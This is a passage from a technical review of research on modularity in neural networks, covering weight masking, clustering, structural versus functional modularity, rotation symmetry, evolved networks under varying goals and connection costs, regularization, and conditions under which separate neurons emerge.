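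Csordás and colleagues asked whether networks use different weights for different operations, and whether they use the same weights when an operation recurs. To test the first, they trained networks to add or multiply two-digit numbers, with the same input and output units for both operations. The networks partly separated the operations, mostly in the middle layers. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation, the feed-forward network tended to perform that operation even when asked for the other. The recurrent network tended to produce invalid answers, which suggests its two operations were more entangled.

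The double-addition task described earlier was designed to test the second question. Networks trained on it learned two adders where one would have been enough, even when they didn't have to do both sums at once. The feed-forward network received only one pair of numbers at a time, and a recurrent network that received the pairs one after the other also learned two adders. Removing the weights for the first pair cut its accuracy on that pair to 4%, while accuracy on the second pair stayed at 96%.

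A series of image tasks gave a similar result. Each task used the same handwritten digits with the pixels rearranged in a new way, so a network could have relearned its first layer and reused the rest. But the network shared few weights between tasks until it began to run out of free ones.

Csordás and colleagues suggest that routing makes reuse difficult. To reuse an adder, a network has to bring each pair of numbers to it in the same format and send each answer to the right place. This is hard to learn because ordinary weights transform information as they move it. Attention may make it easier, since it moves information between positions in a text. Llama uses the same adder for both sums and months, so reuse does occur in at least one large language model.

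Failure to reuse parts can also affect how a network generalizes. The researchers trained networks to translate commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. They then trained a mask on a set of examples in which "jump" appeared only by itself. The weights the mask kept did badly on the missing combinations, although the full network had learned them. The network had apparently stored separate weights for particular combinations instead of one rule for "twice".

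In image classifiers, masking revealed weights that mattered mainly for a single class. Without the weights for airplanes, a network tended to misclassify airplanes as birds and ships, which also often appear against a blue background. The network had evidently kept some features that the three classes share.

### Do clusters have distinct jobs?

Unlike masking, which finds the weights used for a chosen task, clustering a network by its weights doesn't show what each cluster does. Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters in image classifiers have specific functions. They clustered units using either the weights or correlations between the units' activity, then split the clusters by layer. They compared each resulting group with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

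One test measured the importance of a group of neurons by how much accuracy fell when the researchers removed it. An unusually large number of clusters were highly important, but the typical cluster often wasn't. In one network trained on small colour photographs, the clusters found from weights were less important on average than random groups.

Other tests measured coherence, meaning whether the units in a group respond to related things. For each group, the researchers generated an image that activated its units as strongly as possible, reasoning that one image can strongly activate a whole group only if its units detect related features. Clusters usually scored higher than random groups, though often only slightly. In VGG-16, clusters found from the weights scored about 9% to 15% higher.

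The closest test to a dissociation was whether removing a cluster harmed some image classes much more than others. It usually didn't, and the damage was often spread more evenly across classes than when random groups were removed. This isn't decisive, because a group that detects curves or fur would have a distinct function but contribute to recognizing many classes. Still, Hod and colleagues did not identify any cluster's function, and they recommend their method as a way to find groups worth studying. Their results show that clusters in the weights are sometimes related to function, but not that the clusters are modules.

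### Béna and Goodman's experiment

In an ordinary trained network, structure and function both emerge from training, so it is hard to tell how one affects the other. Béna and Goodman fixed the structure in advance. They varied the fraction p of the possible links between their two densely connected groups. The share of all connections that lie inside a group is then 1/(1 + p), and chance would give one half, so

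Q = 1/(1 + p) − 1/2 = (1 − p) / 2(1 + p)

Q is 0 when every link is present and approaches 0.5, the maximum for two groups, as the links disappear.

In the task described earlier, each group saw one handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise.

The researchers measured specialization in three ways:

- Probing: they froze the network and trained a separate classifier to identify each digit from one group's activity.
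- Ablation: they trained a classifier to identify the digits from both groups' activity, then silenced one group to see which digit the classifier could no longer identify.
- Correlation: they held one digit fixed while varying the other, and checked how similar a group's activity remained.

For each measure, a group's score was the strength of its link to one digit minus the strength of its link to the other. A group that revealed only its own digit would score 1, and a group that revealed both equally well would score 0.

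The weak specialization described earlier persisted even when Q exceeded 0.4, and all three measures rose sharply only near the maximum Q. In the 2021 version, which used groups of 100 units and somewhat different measures, Béna and Goodman found little or no specialization at a Q of 0.35, nearly the score of the two triangles. Two of the measures began to rise only after Q passed 0.49, with fewer than 1% of the possible links present. A network can therefore have moderately high structural modularity but almost no functional specialization.

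One reason may be that many links still connect the groups. With 25 units in each group, 10% of the possible links is about 62 in each direction. That is far more than the groups need to exchange one bit, and the loss did not penalize sending more. Activity also passes back and forth over several time steps. *Unifying Dynamical Systems and Graph Theory to Mechanistically Understand Computation* (2026) proposes that structural modules become functional ones only if these longer paths also stay within the groups, which Q does not measure.

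The groups also specialized more when they had fewer units or links, and less when the two digits tended to be the same, since knowing one then helped to predict the other. They specialized much less when both groups received both digits, and then mainly when the groups were so small that neither could recognize both.

Specialization also changed over time, falling as soon as well-connected groups began to communicate. When one digit appeared before the other, the group that had not yet received its own digit began to specialize in the first one.

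The experiment was limited to tiny networks, and Béna and Goodman acknowledge that they could have missed specialized parts spread across both groups, since they examined only the two groups they had built. Their measures also concern what information a group carries. He and colleagues note that information a classifier can extract may play no role in the task, so a group might carry the other digit's identity without using it. The result is still good evidence against inferring function from Q alone. Researchers can instead score connections and function separately, as in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025), which calculates one Q from a network's weights and another from its functional organization.

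### Rotating a layer

The opposite mismatch is also possible, because a network can have separate functions without any sign of them in its individual units. Imagine a layer with two units. The first, x, carries everything the network uses for task A, and the second, y, carries everything it uses for task B. Now replace them with

u = (x + y)/√2 and v = (x − y)/√2

This rotates the layer's coordinates and flips one of them. The next layer can recover x as (u + v)/√2 and y as (u − v)/√2, so if an engineer adjusts its weights to do this, every output stays the same. But neither unit is selective any more. Silencing u leaves the next layer with (x − y)/2 in place of x and (y − x)/2 in place of y, which harms both tasks. As in the earlier example of tasks that depend on a sum and a difference, disabling task A alone requires removing a combination of the units, here (u + v)/√2.

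The rotation also changes the graph. Suppose each original unit has one input and one output of its own. The network then consists of two separate chains, with a Q of 0.5. After the rotation, both units connect to both inputs and both outputs, and no grouping gives a Q above 0.

Weight masks would still work in this small example because the two tasks share units but use different weights. In a deeper network with several rotated layers in a row, the two tasks can also share individual weights.

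The rotation leaves behaviour unchanged only if every step between the weights that produce the activations and the weights that read them is linear. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains that a nonlinear function applied to each unit separately breaks the symmetry. For example, if x is 0 and y is 1, the rotation makes u 0.71 and v −0.71. A function that turns negative values into zero then sets v to zero, so the next layer recovers 0.5 and 0.5 instead of 0 and 1. Reordering the units is still harmless, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) notes, but it doesn't mix their functions.

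Transformers contain both cases. Their feed-forward neurons can't be rotated freely because they apply a nonlinear function. But according to *ARO* (2026), rotating the lists of numbers that carry information between layers leaves a transformer's outputs the same if the same rotation is built into every set of weights that reads from or writes to those lists. *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) confirms this numerically, to about 14 decimal places, and identifies the rescaling step between layers as the only obstacle. Some common versions of that step treat each position in the list differently, so an engineer has to adjust for this before applying the rotation.

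Individual positions in these lists could still be meaningful, because training may favour some coordinates even when the outputs don't depend on the choice of coordinates. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) reports that preferred coordinates emerge, and cites work that attributes them to Adam, a common form of gradient descent that adjusts the step size for each weight separately.

A nonlinear activation function does not guarantee selective units either. Tanh acts on each unit separately, so it rules out a free rotation, yet the tanh networks that Saha and colleagues studied had few selective units. The researchers scored double dissociation between the two tasks, rewarding damage to the targeted task and penalizing damage to the other. Ablating individual units scored 0.00. The score rose to 0.37 when they allowed a rotation first, and to 0.47 with a more general linear transformation. In the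 softplus networks, ablating individual units scored 0.59 without any transformation.

They found a similar pattern in Swin, an image model, when they divided its representation of a picture into one part for content and another for artistic style. They then used each part to find pictures that the model represented similarly. When each part was a set of units, matches from the style part shared a style only 1.1 times as often as matches from the content part. The ratio was 7 after a rotation and 16 after a general transformation. This is weaker evidence than the ablations, since it shows that the information is separable but not that the model uses it separately.

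A negative result from any unit-by-unit measure therefore doesn't show that a network lacks modules, which is one reason researchers were still arguing in 2026 about how much individual neurons reveal. A clean double dissociation between two sets of units is still good evidence of modules, whatever other coordinates were possible. Searching all possible directions can instead produce false positives, because a flexible enough search may find a separation that exists only in the examples it used. Saha and colleagues guarded against this by limiting how far the transformation could distort the network's activity and by testing the ablations on new data.

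## Changing goals and connection costs in evolved networks

Organisms have separate hearts, livers and limbs, but programs that simulate evolution usually produce tangled designs that nobody can divide into working parts. The AI safety researcher John Wentworth and others have studied why, partly in the hope of one day training systems whose goals form a separable part. If natural evolution has some feature that produces modules and most simulations lack it, the same feature may determine whether training a neural network produces them.

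In simulated evolution, a program scores a population of random networks on a task, copies the higher-scoring ones more often and makes random changes to the copies. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* explains that this process produces non-modular networks because they vastly outnumber modular ones and usually perform better. Modularity disappears even when a population starts with it, because there are so many ways to link two modules that some new link nearly always improves the score.

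### Goals that change but keep their parts

In 2005 the systems biologists Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon proposed that simulations lack the right kind of change. They evolved circuits of simple logic gates with four inputs, X, Y, Z and W, each of which was true or false. The circuits had to compute one of two functions:

goal 1: (X XOR Y) AND (Z XOR W)

goal 2: (X XOR Y) OR (Z XOR W)

Kashtan and Alon switched between two goals every 20 generations. Both goals require the same two XOR answers, each of which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. The goals differ only in the final step. Kashtan and Alon called such changes modularly varying goals.

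Circuits that evolved for a single goal had no clearly separate parts. Circuits that evolved under alternating goals developed a separate part for each XOR and a small third part that combined the outputs. They scored much higher on a normalized version of Q than the single-goal circuits, and they adapted to each change of goal within a few generations.

A rough calculation shows why frequent switching could favour modules. Suppose a modular circuit needs one particular mutation to turn AND into OR, and each offspring has a 1 in 100 chance of getting it. In a population of 1,000, about ten offspring per generation will have it. If a non-modular circuit needs three such mutations at once, the chance falls to one in a million, and such an offspring will appear only about once every 1,000 generations, by which time the goal will have changed many times.

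Changing goals produce modules only if the goals keep the same sub-problems. *The Emergence of Modularity in Biological Systems* (2012), a review of this work, reports that randomly changing environments did not produce modules and sped up evolution less than changes that preserved the sub-problems. In a mathematical model, Kashtan and colleagues found that modularity declined once the goals stopped varying.

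### The failed replication

In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, tried to replicate the result with Wentworth as their mentor and tentatively concluded that they could not. They tested only Kashtan and Alon's other experiment, in which tiny neural networks evolved to detect patterns on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel image. The goal alternated between detecting both patterns and detecting at least one. The team's networks were not modular whether or not the goal changed, across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and rules for choosing parents. The team did not exactly copy the original rule for choosing parents, but they reasoned that a general effect shouldn't depend on such details.

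They suggested that repeatedly switching between the same two goals might favour the few tangled networks that solve the first goal and happen to be one or two mutations away from solving the second. These networks would adapt badly to any other change. The team proposed drawing each new goal at random from a large set with the same sub-problems, so that no network could specialize in a particular switch. They also acknowledged a simpler possibility, that their search could not find the modular solutions at all.

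A reader of the team's proposals later tried random goals with gradient descent. The network received two handwritten digits side by side and had to output either their sum (the fixed goal) or a weighted sum whose weights changed every ten passes through the data (the varying goals). If the network processed the digits separately, replacing one should leave much of its activity unchanged, so the reader replaced one digit and measured the change. Relative to the size of the activity, the average change was 0.68 with the fixed goal and 0.55 with varying goals. This is weak evidence that varying goals encourage separate processing, because it comes from about four runs of each kind, and training with varying goals sometimes failed completely.

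Results from simulated gene networks are also mixed. The simulations in *Antagonistic Coevolution Drives Whack-a-Mole Sensitivity in Gene Regulatory Networks* alternated between target patterns of gene activity, and modularity did not increase under any combination of settings, even when only half the pattern alternated. By contrast, *On the role of sparseness in the evolution of modularity* reports that selecting for a second pattern in addition to the first increased modularity, especially in networks with few connections.

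The way mutations work may explain some of the disagreement. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to a connection's strength with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. When the goals had separate parts, only multiplication produced modules. A connection near zero stays near zero when multiplied, so useless connections shrink and rarely return, whereas random additions keep restoring them. Varying goals evidently can produce modules, but the result depends on details that one would not expect to matter in a general law of evolution.

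### The cost of connections

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, tested a different explanation, that modules are a by-product of keeping connections few and short. Nerve fibres take material to build and energy to run, and long ones delay signals. A network under pressure to limit its connections should lose the links between parts that exchange little useful information.

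Their main task used the same kind of eight-pixel image, which they called a retina. Networks had to answer whether an object was present on both the left and the right, for all 256 possible images. In one set of runs, selection depended on performance alone. In the other, it also favoured a low connection cost:

cost = sum over connections of (length)²

The program placed the units where this sum was smallest, so a poor layout did not add to a network's connection cost. Connection cost counted in only a quarter of the comparisons between networks, so performance was the stronger pressure. Each set had 50 runs, and each run evolved 1,000 networks for 25,000 generations. For the last two rows of the table, Clune and colleagues took 50 networks of each kind that already performed perfectly and changed the goal once.

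| Result | Performance alone | Performance and cost |
|---|---|---|
| Median Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Median share of correct answers | 98% | 100% |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate groups | 0% | 56% |
| Runs with a unit that solves each side perfectly | 0% | 39% |
| Median generations to adapt from "both" to "either" | 65 | 3 |
| Median generations to adapt from "either" to "both" | 222.5 | 12 |

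The networks with a connection cost performed the task better, even though they also had to keep that cost low. One reason may be that they had fewer units and connections, so evolution had fewer settings to get right. Being small could also have helped them adapt, because the cost stayed in place after the goal changed. The experiment therefore does not separate the benefit of modules from the benefit of small size.

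To see why selection for performance alone had not produced modules, Clune and colleagues searched for the best-performing network at each combination of connection cost and modularity. They found networks with perfect performance throughout the range, including many with high connection costs and low modularity, so selection for performance alone did not favor modular networks. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, however, lower cost went with higher modularity.

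The effect didn't depend on connection length. Penalizing the number of connections gave similar results, as did mixing the positions of the left and right inputs. But making mutations ten times more likely to remove a connection than to add one did not produce modules, so selection itself had to penalize connections.

A connection cost also raised Q, though by less than on the retina task, when the task was to decide whether any four pixels were on, which has no separate halves. A connection cost can therefore create clusters that don't correspond to separate subtasks. Even on the retina task, the inputs for the two sides ended up in separate groups in only about half the runs.

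Clune and colleagues also alternated the goals, and their results support Kashtan and Alon's. When the goals changed at a suitable rate, varying them produced networks about as modular as a connection cost did. When they changed too slowly, the connection cost produced more modular networks. Combining the two gave more modularity than either alone. Because the tasks were nearly identical, this makes it less likely that the AI Safety Camp team's result reflects a general failure of varying goals.

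A follow-up, *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills*, evolved networks that also learned during their simulated lives, with different associations to learn in summer and winter. A connection cost again increased both modularity and performance.

Connection costs can also encourage modules to form under gradient descent. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) describes small networks that learned by trial and error to move around simple environments. The researchers added a penalty for long connections to the loss and repeatedly moved neurons to shorten them. As the penalty increased, the networks formed separate parts for moving along different axes, each using the coordinates for its axis. In a task that involved finding a particular key, both parts continued to use the key's identity because both needed it. At high penalties, some networks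 also relied more on information about the goal and less on information about obstacles, so penalizing long connections can cause a network to lose useful information.

### Ordinary regularization

Engineers already penalize connections during training, but they do it to stop a network from fitting its examples too closely. Techniques with this purpose are called regularization. An L1 penalty adds the sizes of all the weights to the loss, and an L2 penalty adds their squares. Weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step, has much the same effect as L2. The LessWrong forum post *regularization causes modularity causes generalization* argues that all these techniques work like connection costs. It adds that dropout, by disabling random units, favors networks whose parts can substitute for one another.

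The rotated network described earlier shows why the penalties are not interchangeable. The rotation turns two separate chains, with four connections of weight 1 in total, into a network with eight connections of weight 1/√2 (about 0.71) and the same outputs.

| Charge | Separate chains | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Number of connections | 4 | 8 |
| Sum of weights (L1) | 4 | 5.66 |
| Sum of squared weights (L2) | 4 | 4 |

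A penalty on the number of connections favours separate chains, as does an L1 penalty. An L2 penalty is the same whether or not the chains are separate, so it does not push training towards keeping them separate.

Qian, Liang and Fiete confirmed this in a deeper, nonlinear network (*Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, 2025). The network had four inputs and four outputs, and each output depended on only one input, so four separate channels would have been enough. With an L2 penalty, the network mixed the inputs in its early layers and separated them later. In a simpler linear network, an L1 penalty removed many connections, but the remaining ones did not form modules. Filan and colleagues also found that an L1 penalty did not make their digit networks more clusterable.

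Dropout produced modules in the experiments by Qian and colleagues, as did other noise that grows with a unit's activity. In a tangled network, the effects of irrelevant inputs have to cancel out before they reach the output. Those inputs also make units more active, so this kind of noise makes the cancellation less exact, a problem that separate channels avoid. A penalty that multiplies each squared weight by the squared activity of the unit it comes from also produced modules, without any noise.

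But even the successful penalty needed a lot of data. A network needs enough examples to learn that an output doesn't depend on the other inputs, and Qian and colleagues found that this number grows exponentially with the number of separate parts. If each part alone needed ten examples, four parts would need on the order of 10⁴ and eight parts 10⁸. The LessWrong post is right about dropout in at least some networks, but its claim about weight penalties is too broad.

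### Modules that nobody selected for

Varying goals and connection costs both work by favouring some networks over others. In a model that Mikail Khona, Sarthak Chandra and Ila Fiete described in *Nature* in 2025, modules instead form because of how neighbouring cells interact, whether or not the modules help with any task.

Their main example is grid cells, neurons that fire when an animal reaches any of a set of points arranged in a repeating triangular pattern. The distance between points varies across cells in steps, with cells of similar spacing forming a module. Kang and Balasubramanian (2019) note in *A geometric attractor mechanism for self-organization of entorhinal grid modules* that spacing increases from one module to the next by an average factor of 1.4 to 1.7.

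Khona and colleagues showed that a smooth change in cell properties is enough to produce sharp boundaries when nearby cells also compete, without genes that switch on in one region and off in the next. Chandra calls this process peak selection. In the model, each possible spacing is like a hill, and the cells settle on the highest one. The heights of the hills change gradually along the brain region, so one hill stays highest for a while until another overtakes it, and the spacing jumps. The result is a few distinct spacings with sharp boundaries between them.

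Kang and Balasubramanian had already obtained discrete modules from a smooth gradient in a related model, in which cells inhibited one another over steadily increasing distances. According to MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, the newer model also applies to species that form distinct communities along a gradual change in climate, and the number of modules stays the same when the system grows. The newer model predicts that researchers may find no gene or cell property that changes abruptly at the boundary between two grid modules. Natural selection didn't have to select for the modules themselves, though it may have shaped the interactions between cells.

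### Whether language models meet these conditions

Developers train language models on large batches that mix text on many subjects, and each step follows the average gradient over the batch. The goal therefore stays almost the same from one step to the next. Text also usually contains clues about which task applies, so a model can learn to compute AND after one instruction and OR after another, then switch between them without changing any weights. Kashtan and Alon's circuits benefited from modules because they had to be rewired each time the goal changed, but a language model doesn't need rewiring to switch tasks.

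Developers change the goal only a few times during training, for example from predicting text to following instructions, and gradient descent does not discard models that adapt slowly. Mixed tasks could still favour modules in some other way, as they did in the gene networks that had to produce two patterns.

Connection costs are also mostly absent. Connections in a transformer have no length, and the loss does not include the time signals take to travel between computer chips. In an ordinary layer, a weight of zero takes as much memory and computation as any other, so having fewer connections saves neither. Weight decay does penalize connections, but the rotation above leaves the penalty unchanged. It also has little effect on weak connections, because halving a weight cuts its L2 penalty to a quarter. Dropout would be a better candidate, but developers often leave it out when they train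 large models.

Peak selection needs units that have positions, compete with their neighbours and differ gradually from place to place. The neurons in a transformer layer have no positions relative to one another, and those in a standard feed-forward layer are not connected to each other. The order of the layers is the nearest thing to a gradient, but neighbouring layers pass information forward rather than compete.

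Selecting networks for prediction alone doesn't seem to make up for these missing pressures. In *Evolutionary Optimization Reveals Structural Constraints on Reservoir Architecture for Spatiotemporal Chaos*, Dehghani (2026) evolved networks to predict a chaotic flow. Their predictions improved and connection cost fell, but modularity stayed within a narrow, intermediate range. The comparison with language models is loose because evolution could adjust only five general settings, such as network size and number of connections, while the wiring itself remained random.

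If this account is right, a language model trained in the usual way will have little more structural modularity than a suitable random baseline. Penalizing distance between connected units should increase modularity, as it did in the small navigation networks. Further training on one new task should also tend to disturb other abilities. Finding strongly separated clusters in a model trained without any connection penalty would be evidence against this account.

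The prediction is about connections, so functional specialization could still arise from the tasks themselves. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) found that specialized groups of neurons can form without any anatomical constraint when a network has to respond differently in different contexts. In their networks, this happened only when the input was low-dimensional, meaning a few independent quantities could describe it. Text takes far more quantities to describe, so their result gives little reason to expect separate groups of neurons near a language model's input. Such groups might form in later layers if those layers reduce the text to a few quantities that matter for the task.

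## When separate neurons beat shared ones

Even without a penalty on connections, a network's tasks can favour separate neurons. Tasks that share neurons can interfere with each other, but they can also benefit from each other's training. Whether training separates the tasks depends partly on which effect is larger.

### Interference and reuse

Tasks can interfere while a network processes an input or while it learns. Interference in processing occurs when the codes for two quantities collide. Suppose a network has to represent three quantities, each between 0 and 1, with only two neurons, whose activity can be positive or negative. It can give each quantity its own direction in the two neurons' activity, 120 degrees apart:

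(1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87)

To recover a quantity, the next layer takes the dot product of the activity and that quantity's direction, then turns negative results into zero. If only the first quantity is present, at full strength, the dot products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, so the next layer correctly gets 1, 0 and 0. If the first two are both present at full strength, the dot products are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the next layer gets only half the true strength of each. Sharing neurons does no harm here as long as the quantities never occur together.

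Interference occurs when an update that helps one task harms another. Suppose tasks A and B share a weight w, and A's loss is (w − 1)² while B's is (w + 1)². Training on A alone moves w to 1. Training on B afterwards moves w to −1, which raises A's loss from 0 to 4. Training on both tasks together settles at w = 0, where each has a loss of 1. If each task had its own weight, both losses could fall to 0.

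Sharing helps when the tasks need the same weight value. If B's loss were also (w − 1)², training on each example of B would move w toward the value A needs. Separate weights would each have to learn that value from only their own task's examples. The benefit of sharing grows with the number of tasks that need the same computation, and it is largest for tasks with few examples of their own.

### The cost of mixing two quantities

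Separate neurons can be the better choice even when a network makes no errors. Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Range, Not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations*, derived the exact conditions for a simple model of a brain circuit. The model encodes several sources, which are quantities that vary from one example to the next, such as an animal's position. Each neuron's activity is a weighted sum of the sources plus a fixed offset. Activity cannot be negative, because a real neuron can't fire fewer than zero times, and the network must be able to recover every source exactly. Among all the networks that meet these requirements, the best one has the lowest value of

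average squared activity + λ × (sum of squared weights)

where λ sets how much the weights cost relative to activity.

Suppose two uncorrelated sources each range from −1 to 1 with an average of zero. Each neuron needs an offset large enough to keep its activity from going below zero, and its penalty is the square of that offset. If both sources can be −1 at once, a neuron that codes their sum needs an offset of 2, for a penalty of 2² = 4. Two neurons that code one source each need offsets of only 1, so separate neurons have the lower total penalty, 1² + 1² = 2. But if the sources are never both low and their sum never falls below −1, the mixed neuron needs an offset of only 1, and mixing has the lower penalty, 1² = 1.

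This comparison leaves out several terms. The full average squared activity is

mixed neuron: V₁ + V₂ + 2C + (its offset)²

separate neurons: V₁ + V₂ + (first offset)² + (second offset)²

The source variances, V₁ and V₂, are the same in both cases and cancel. The covariance, C, is zero because the sources are uncorrelated. Separate neurons already minimize the penalty on the weights for any given coding strength, and adding a very small amount of mixing barely changes it, so the value of λ doesn't affect whether the best network mixes its sources. The network can't recover either source from a sum alone, so this neuron has to be one of several that together let it recover both.

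Two small sets of examples show the totals. In the first, the four combinations of −1 and 1 are equally common. In the second, (1, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1) each make up a quarter of the examples, while (−1, 1) and (1, −1) make up an eighth each. In both sets, each of the two values averages zero, and the two are uncorrelated.

| | Both sources can be −1 at once | Sum never falls below −1 |
|---|---|---|
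| Cost of the offset, mixed neuron | 4 | 1 |
| Cost of the offsets, separate neurons | 2 | 2 |
| Average squared activity, mixed neuron | 6 | 2.5 |
| Average squared activity, separate neurons | 4 | 3.5 |

A neuron can mix two sources in any proportion, so Dorrell and colleagues' general condition covers every pair of nonzero weights w₁ and w₂. The best network keeps the sources apart only if, for all of them,

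(lowest value of w₁s₁ + w₂s₂)² + 2w₁w₂C > (w₁ × lowest s₁)² + (w₂ × lowest s₂)²

Here s₁ and s₂ are the sources after subtracting their averages, with signs chosen so that each source's lowest value is no further from zero than its highest. A positive correlation raises the penalty for coding the sum and lowers it for coding the difference, which requires one negative weight. But if all four combinations of the sources' extreme values occur, separate neurons are still better, however strong the correlation is. The title contrasts range with independence because two sources can be far from independent and still cover their full joint range.

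Requiring the network to recover every source exactly gives rare examples too much influence. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single example switched the best network from separate to mixed neurons. When they allowed the network some error, very rare examples had no effect, so in practice an extreme combination has to occur often enough to affect the network.

### Testing the range condition

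Suppose a network has to produce two oscillating signals, cos(t) and cos(2t). When cos(t) is −1, cos(2t) is 1, so the two are never at their lowest together. Their sum never falls below −1.125, which gives a neuron that codes the sum an offset penalty of about 1.27, compared with 2 for separate neurons. If the ratio of the two frequencies is irrational, such as √2, both signals eventually come arbitrarily close to −1 at the same time, and the offset penalty for mixing them approaches 4. Dorrell and colleagues trained recurrent networks, in which activity feeds back from one moment to the next, on pairs of oscillating signals. The networks mixed frequencies when one was a multiple of the other and separated them when the ratio was irrational.

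In another experiment, a network received images with a single lit pixel and had to output two numbers from one to nine, one for the region the pixel was in and one for its position within that region. When the two numbers varied independently, the hidden layer represented them in separate neurons, but only if the researchers kept activity non-negative and penalized both activity and weights. Removing examples from the corners of the range, such as those with two low numbers, made neurons mix the two answers, but removing the diagonal did not. Correlating the answers without removing corners had a weaker effect than removing them, even when the answers were equally informative about each other in both cases.

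The theory also explains a difference between two experiments on grid cells. In the first, the cells' firing patterns warped towards places with rewards. In the second, rewards rotated the patterns, but the cells still coded only position. The first experiment kept the possible reward locations fixed for a day, so many combinations of reward and position never occurred. The second alternated fixed locations with random ones. Dorrell and colleagues reproduced the contrast in networks that tracked their own position and their distance and direction from a reward. The networks used separate neurons for these two kinds of information unless every room had fixed reward locations, in which case individual neurons coded both.

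Their simulations also show how researchers could overlook separate neurons. A network tracked three objects whose positions were correlated, and each neuron coded the position of only one object. A researcher who knew about only two of the objects would have found neurons that seemed to mix them, because the activity of the third object's neurons was correlated with both positions.

Ordinary trained networks meet some of the theory's assumptions. Many use an activation function that turns negative values into zero, and weight decay penalizes large weights, but engineers seldom penalize activity. Many skills also differ from the theory's sources because they are idle most of the time. If two quantities are zero when idle and never negative, a neuron that codes their sum needs no offset. Its average squared activity exceeds the combined average for two separate neurons by twice the average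 product of the quantities. That product is zero if the two are never active together. Saving energy is therefore a weak reason to separate two skills that a network rarely uses at the same time, such as translating poetry and debugging a program.

### Earlier experiments with several tasks

Researchers had already found separate groups of neurons in networks trained on several tasks. In 2019 neuroscientists trained recurrent networks on 20 tasks, most of them common in research on monkeys. The tasks involved remembering stimuli, comparing them, sorting them into categories or responding in the opposite direction. An extra input specified the task. After training on all the tasks together, one network of 256 units had about 15 clusters, each active in its own subset of tasks.

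In two of the tasks, the network saw two streams of evidence and had to make a decision based on only one of them. Silencing the units that were active mainly when the first stream mattered made the network fail at that task but left the other decision tasks intact. Silencing the units for the second stream made it fail when the second stream mattered. Another group of units was active in both tasks, and silencing it impaired all the decision tasks. The network thus had specialized parts for selecting evidence and a shared part for deciding.

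The neuroscientists then trained 256 networks with different designs, and the activation function had the largest effect on the number of clusters. Among networks whose units had no upper limit on their activity, more than 80% had over five clusters. Among those that used tanh, or a version of tanh that sets negative values to zero, about 80% had only two clusters, the minimum possible with this method.

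Dorrell and colleagues' theory explains this only in part. Units that can be negative don't need offsets, which might be why ordinary tanh produced few clusters. But the modified tanh units could not be negative, so this doesn't explain their results. Under the theory, units separate mainly because activity is penalized, yet penalties on activity had much less effect than the activation function. Having few clusters of units also doesn't necessarily mean having few modules, since Saha and colleagues later separated tasks in tanh networks by removing combinations of units.

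The order of training also mattered. When the networks learned the tasks one after another, with a method that protected the weights most important to earlier tasks, most units took part in both of the evidence-selection tasks. Protecting old weights can lead a network to reuse existing units for a new task rather than assign it to new ones. Activity recorded from the frontal cortex of monkeys doing similar tasks resembled activity in these networks more than in networks that had learned all the tasks together.

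In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues compared vision networks trained to recognize faces, objects or both. Networks trained only on objects were poor at recognizing faces, and vice versa. A network trained on both developed largely separate systems for the two tasks, although nothing in its design required this. Other visual categories also separated, to varying degrees, so faces are not a unique case.

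Learning about faces does not always produce separate parts for identity and expression. *Challenging the Classical View* reports that networks trained to recognize expressions also came to represent identity, and that networks trained to recognize identity came to represent expressions. These representations improved from layer to layer in trained networks but not in untrained ones. The results contrast with a traditional view in neuroscience that the brain recognizes identity and expression by separate routes. Identity and expression may share useful features, such as the shapes of the eyes and mouth, more than faces and objects do. However, the experiment trained each network on only one of the tasks, so it shows that the features overlap but not that a network trained on both would keep a single system.

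### Sparsity and parts that work alone

The capacity to learn separate parts doesn't guarantee compact ones. Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested whether a penalty on weights would concentrate each task in fewer of them. Their main network had three hidden layers of 300 units. It received two binary numbers, a and b, of seven digits each, and had to compute five results at once:

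a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b)

Each rule had its own output units, but nothing else in the design divided the network. After training, the researchers silenced each weight in turn and measured how much each rule's output changed. For each rule, they kept the quarter of the weights in each layer that had the largest effect, excluding any that had none, and set the rest to zero. The resulting sub-network usually kept much of its accuracy on its own rule and lost more accuracy on the others.

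Without an L1 penalty, a sub-network contained about a quarter of all the weights and still performed its own rule incompletely. With a strong L1 penalty, it contained far fewer weights and was nearly as accurate on its rule as the full network. An L2 penalty gave larger sub-networks that performed worse, as in the earlier comparison of the two penalties.

Shi and colleagues also scored how specialized each layer was, from 0 if the importance of its weights was spread evenly across rules to 1 if each weight mattered for only one rule. Without a penalty, the median scores for the first, second and third layers were 0.28, 0.38 and 0.28. With a strong L1 penalty, the last layer's score rose to 0.88 during training, while the first layer stayed relatively unspecialized. Early layers probably compute features that several rules can use.

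Shi and colleagues measured contributions to tasks, while the earlier experiments measured connections, so their result need not conflict with the finding that L1 penalties do not reliably produce clusters. Their design also had separate output units for each rule, so a penalty on weights favored late units that served only one set of outputs. A language model uses the same outputs to answer every kind of question, so it lacks this particular pressure to specialize.

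The pattern held for logical rules, pairs of handwritten digits and a very small transformer. Keeping only the weights for addition shows that they are nearly enough for it. But unlike a dissociation, this test does not show that removing them would leave multiplication intact, since multiplication may use some of the same weights. The loss on other rules is also hard to judge, because accuracy was the share of correct binary digits, and guessing gets many of them right.

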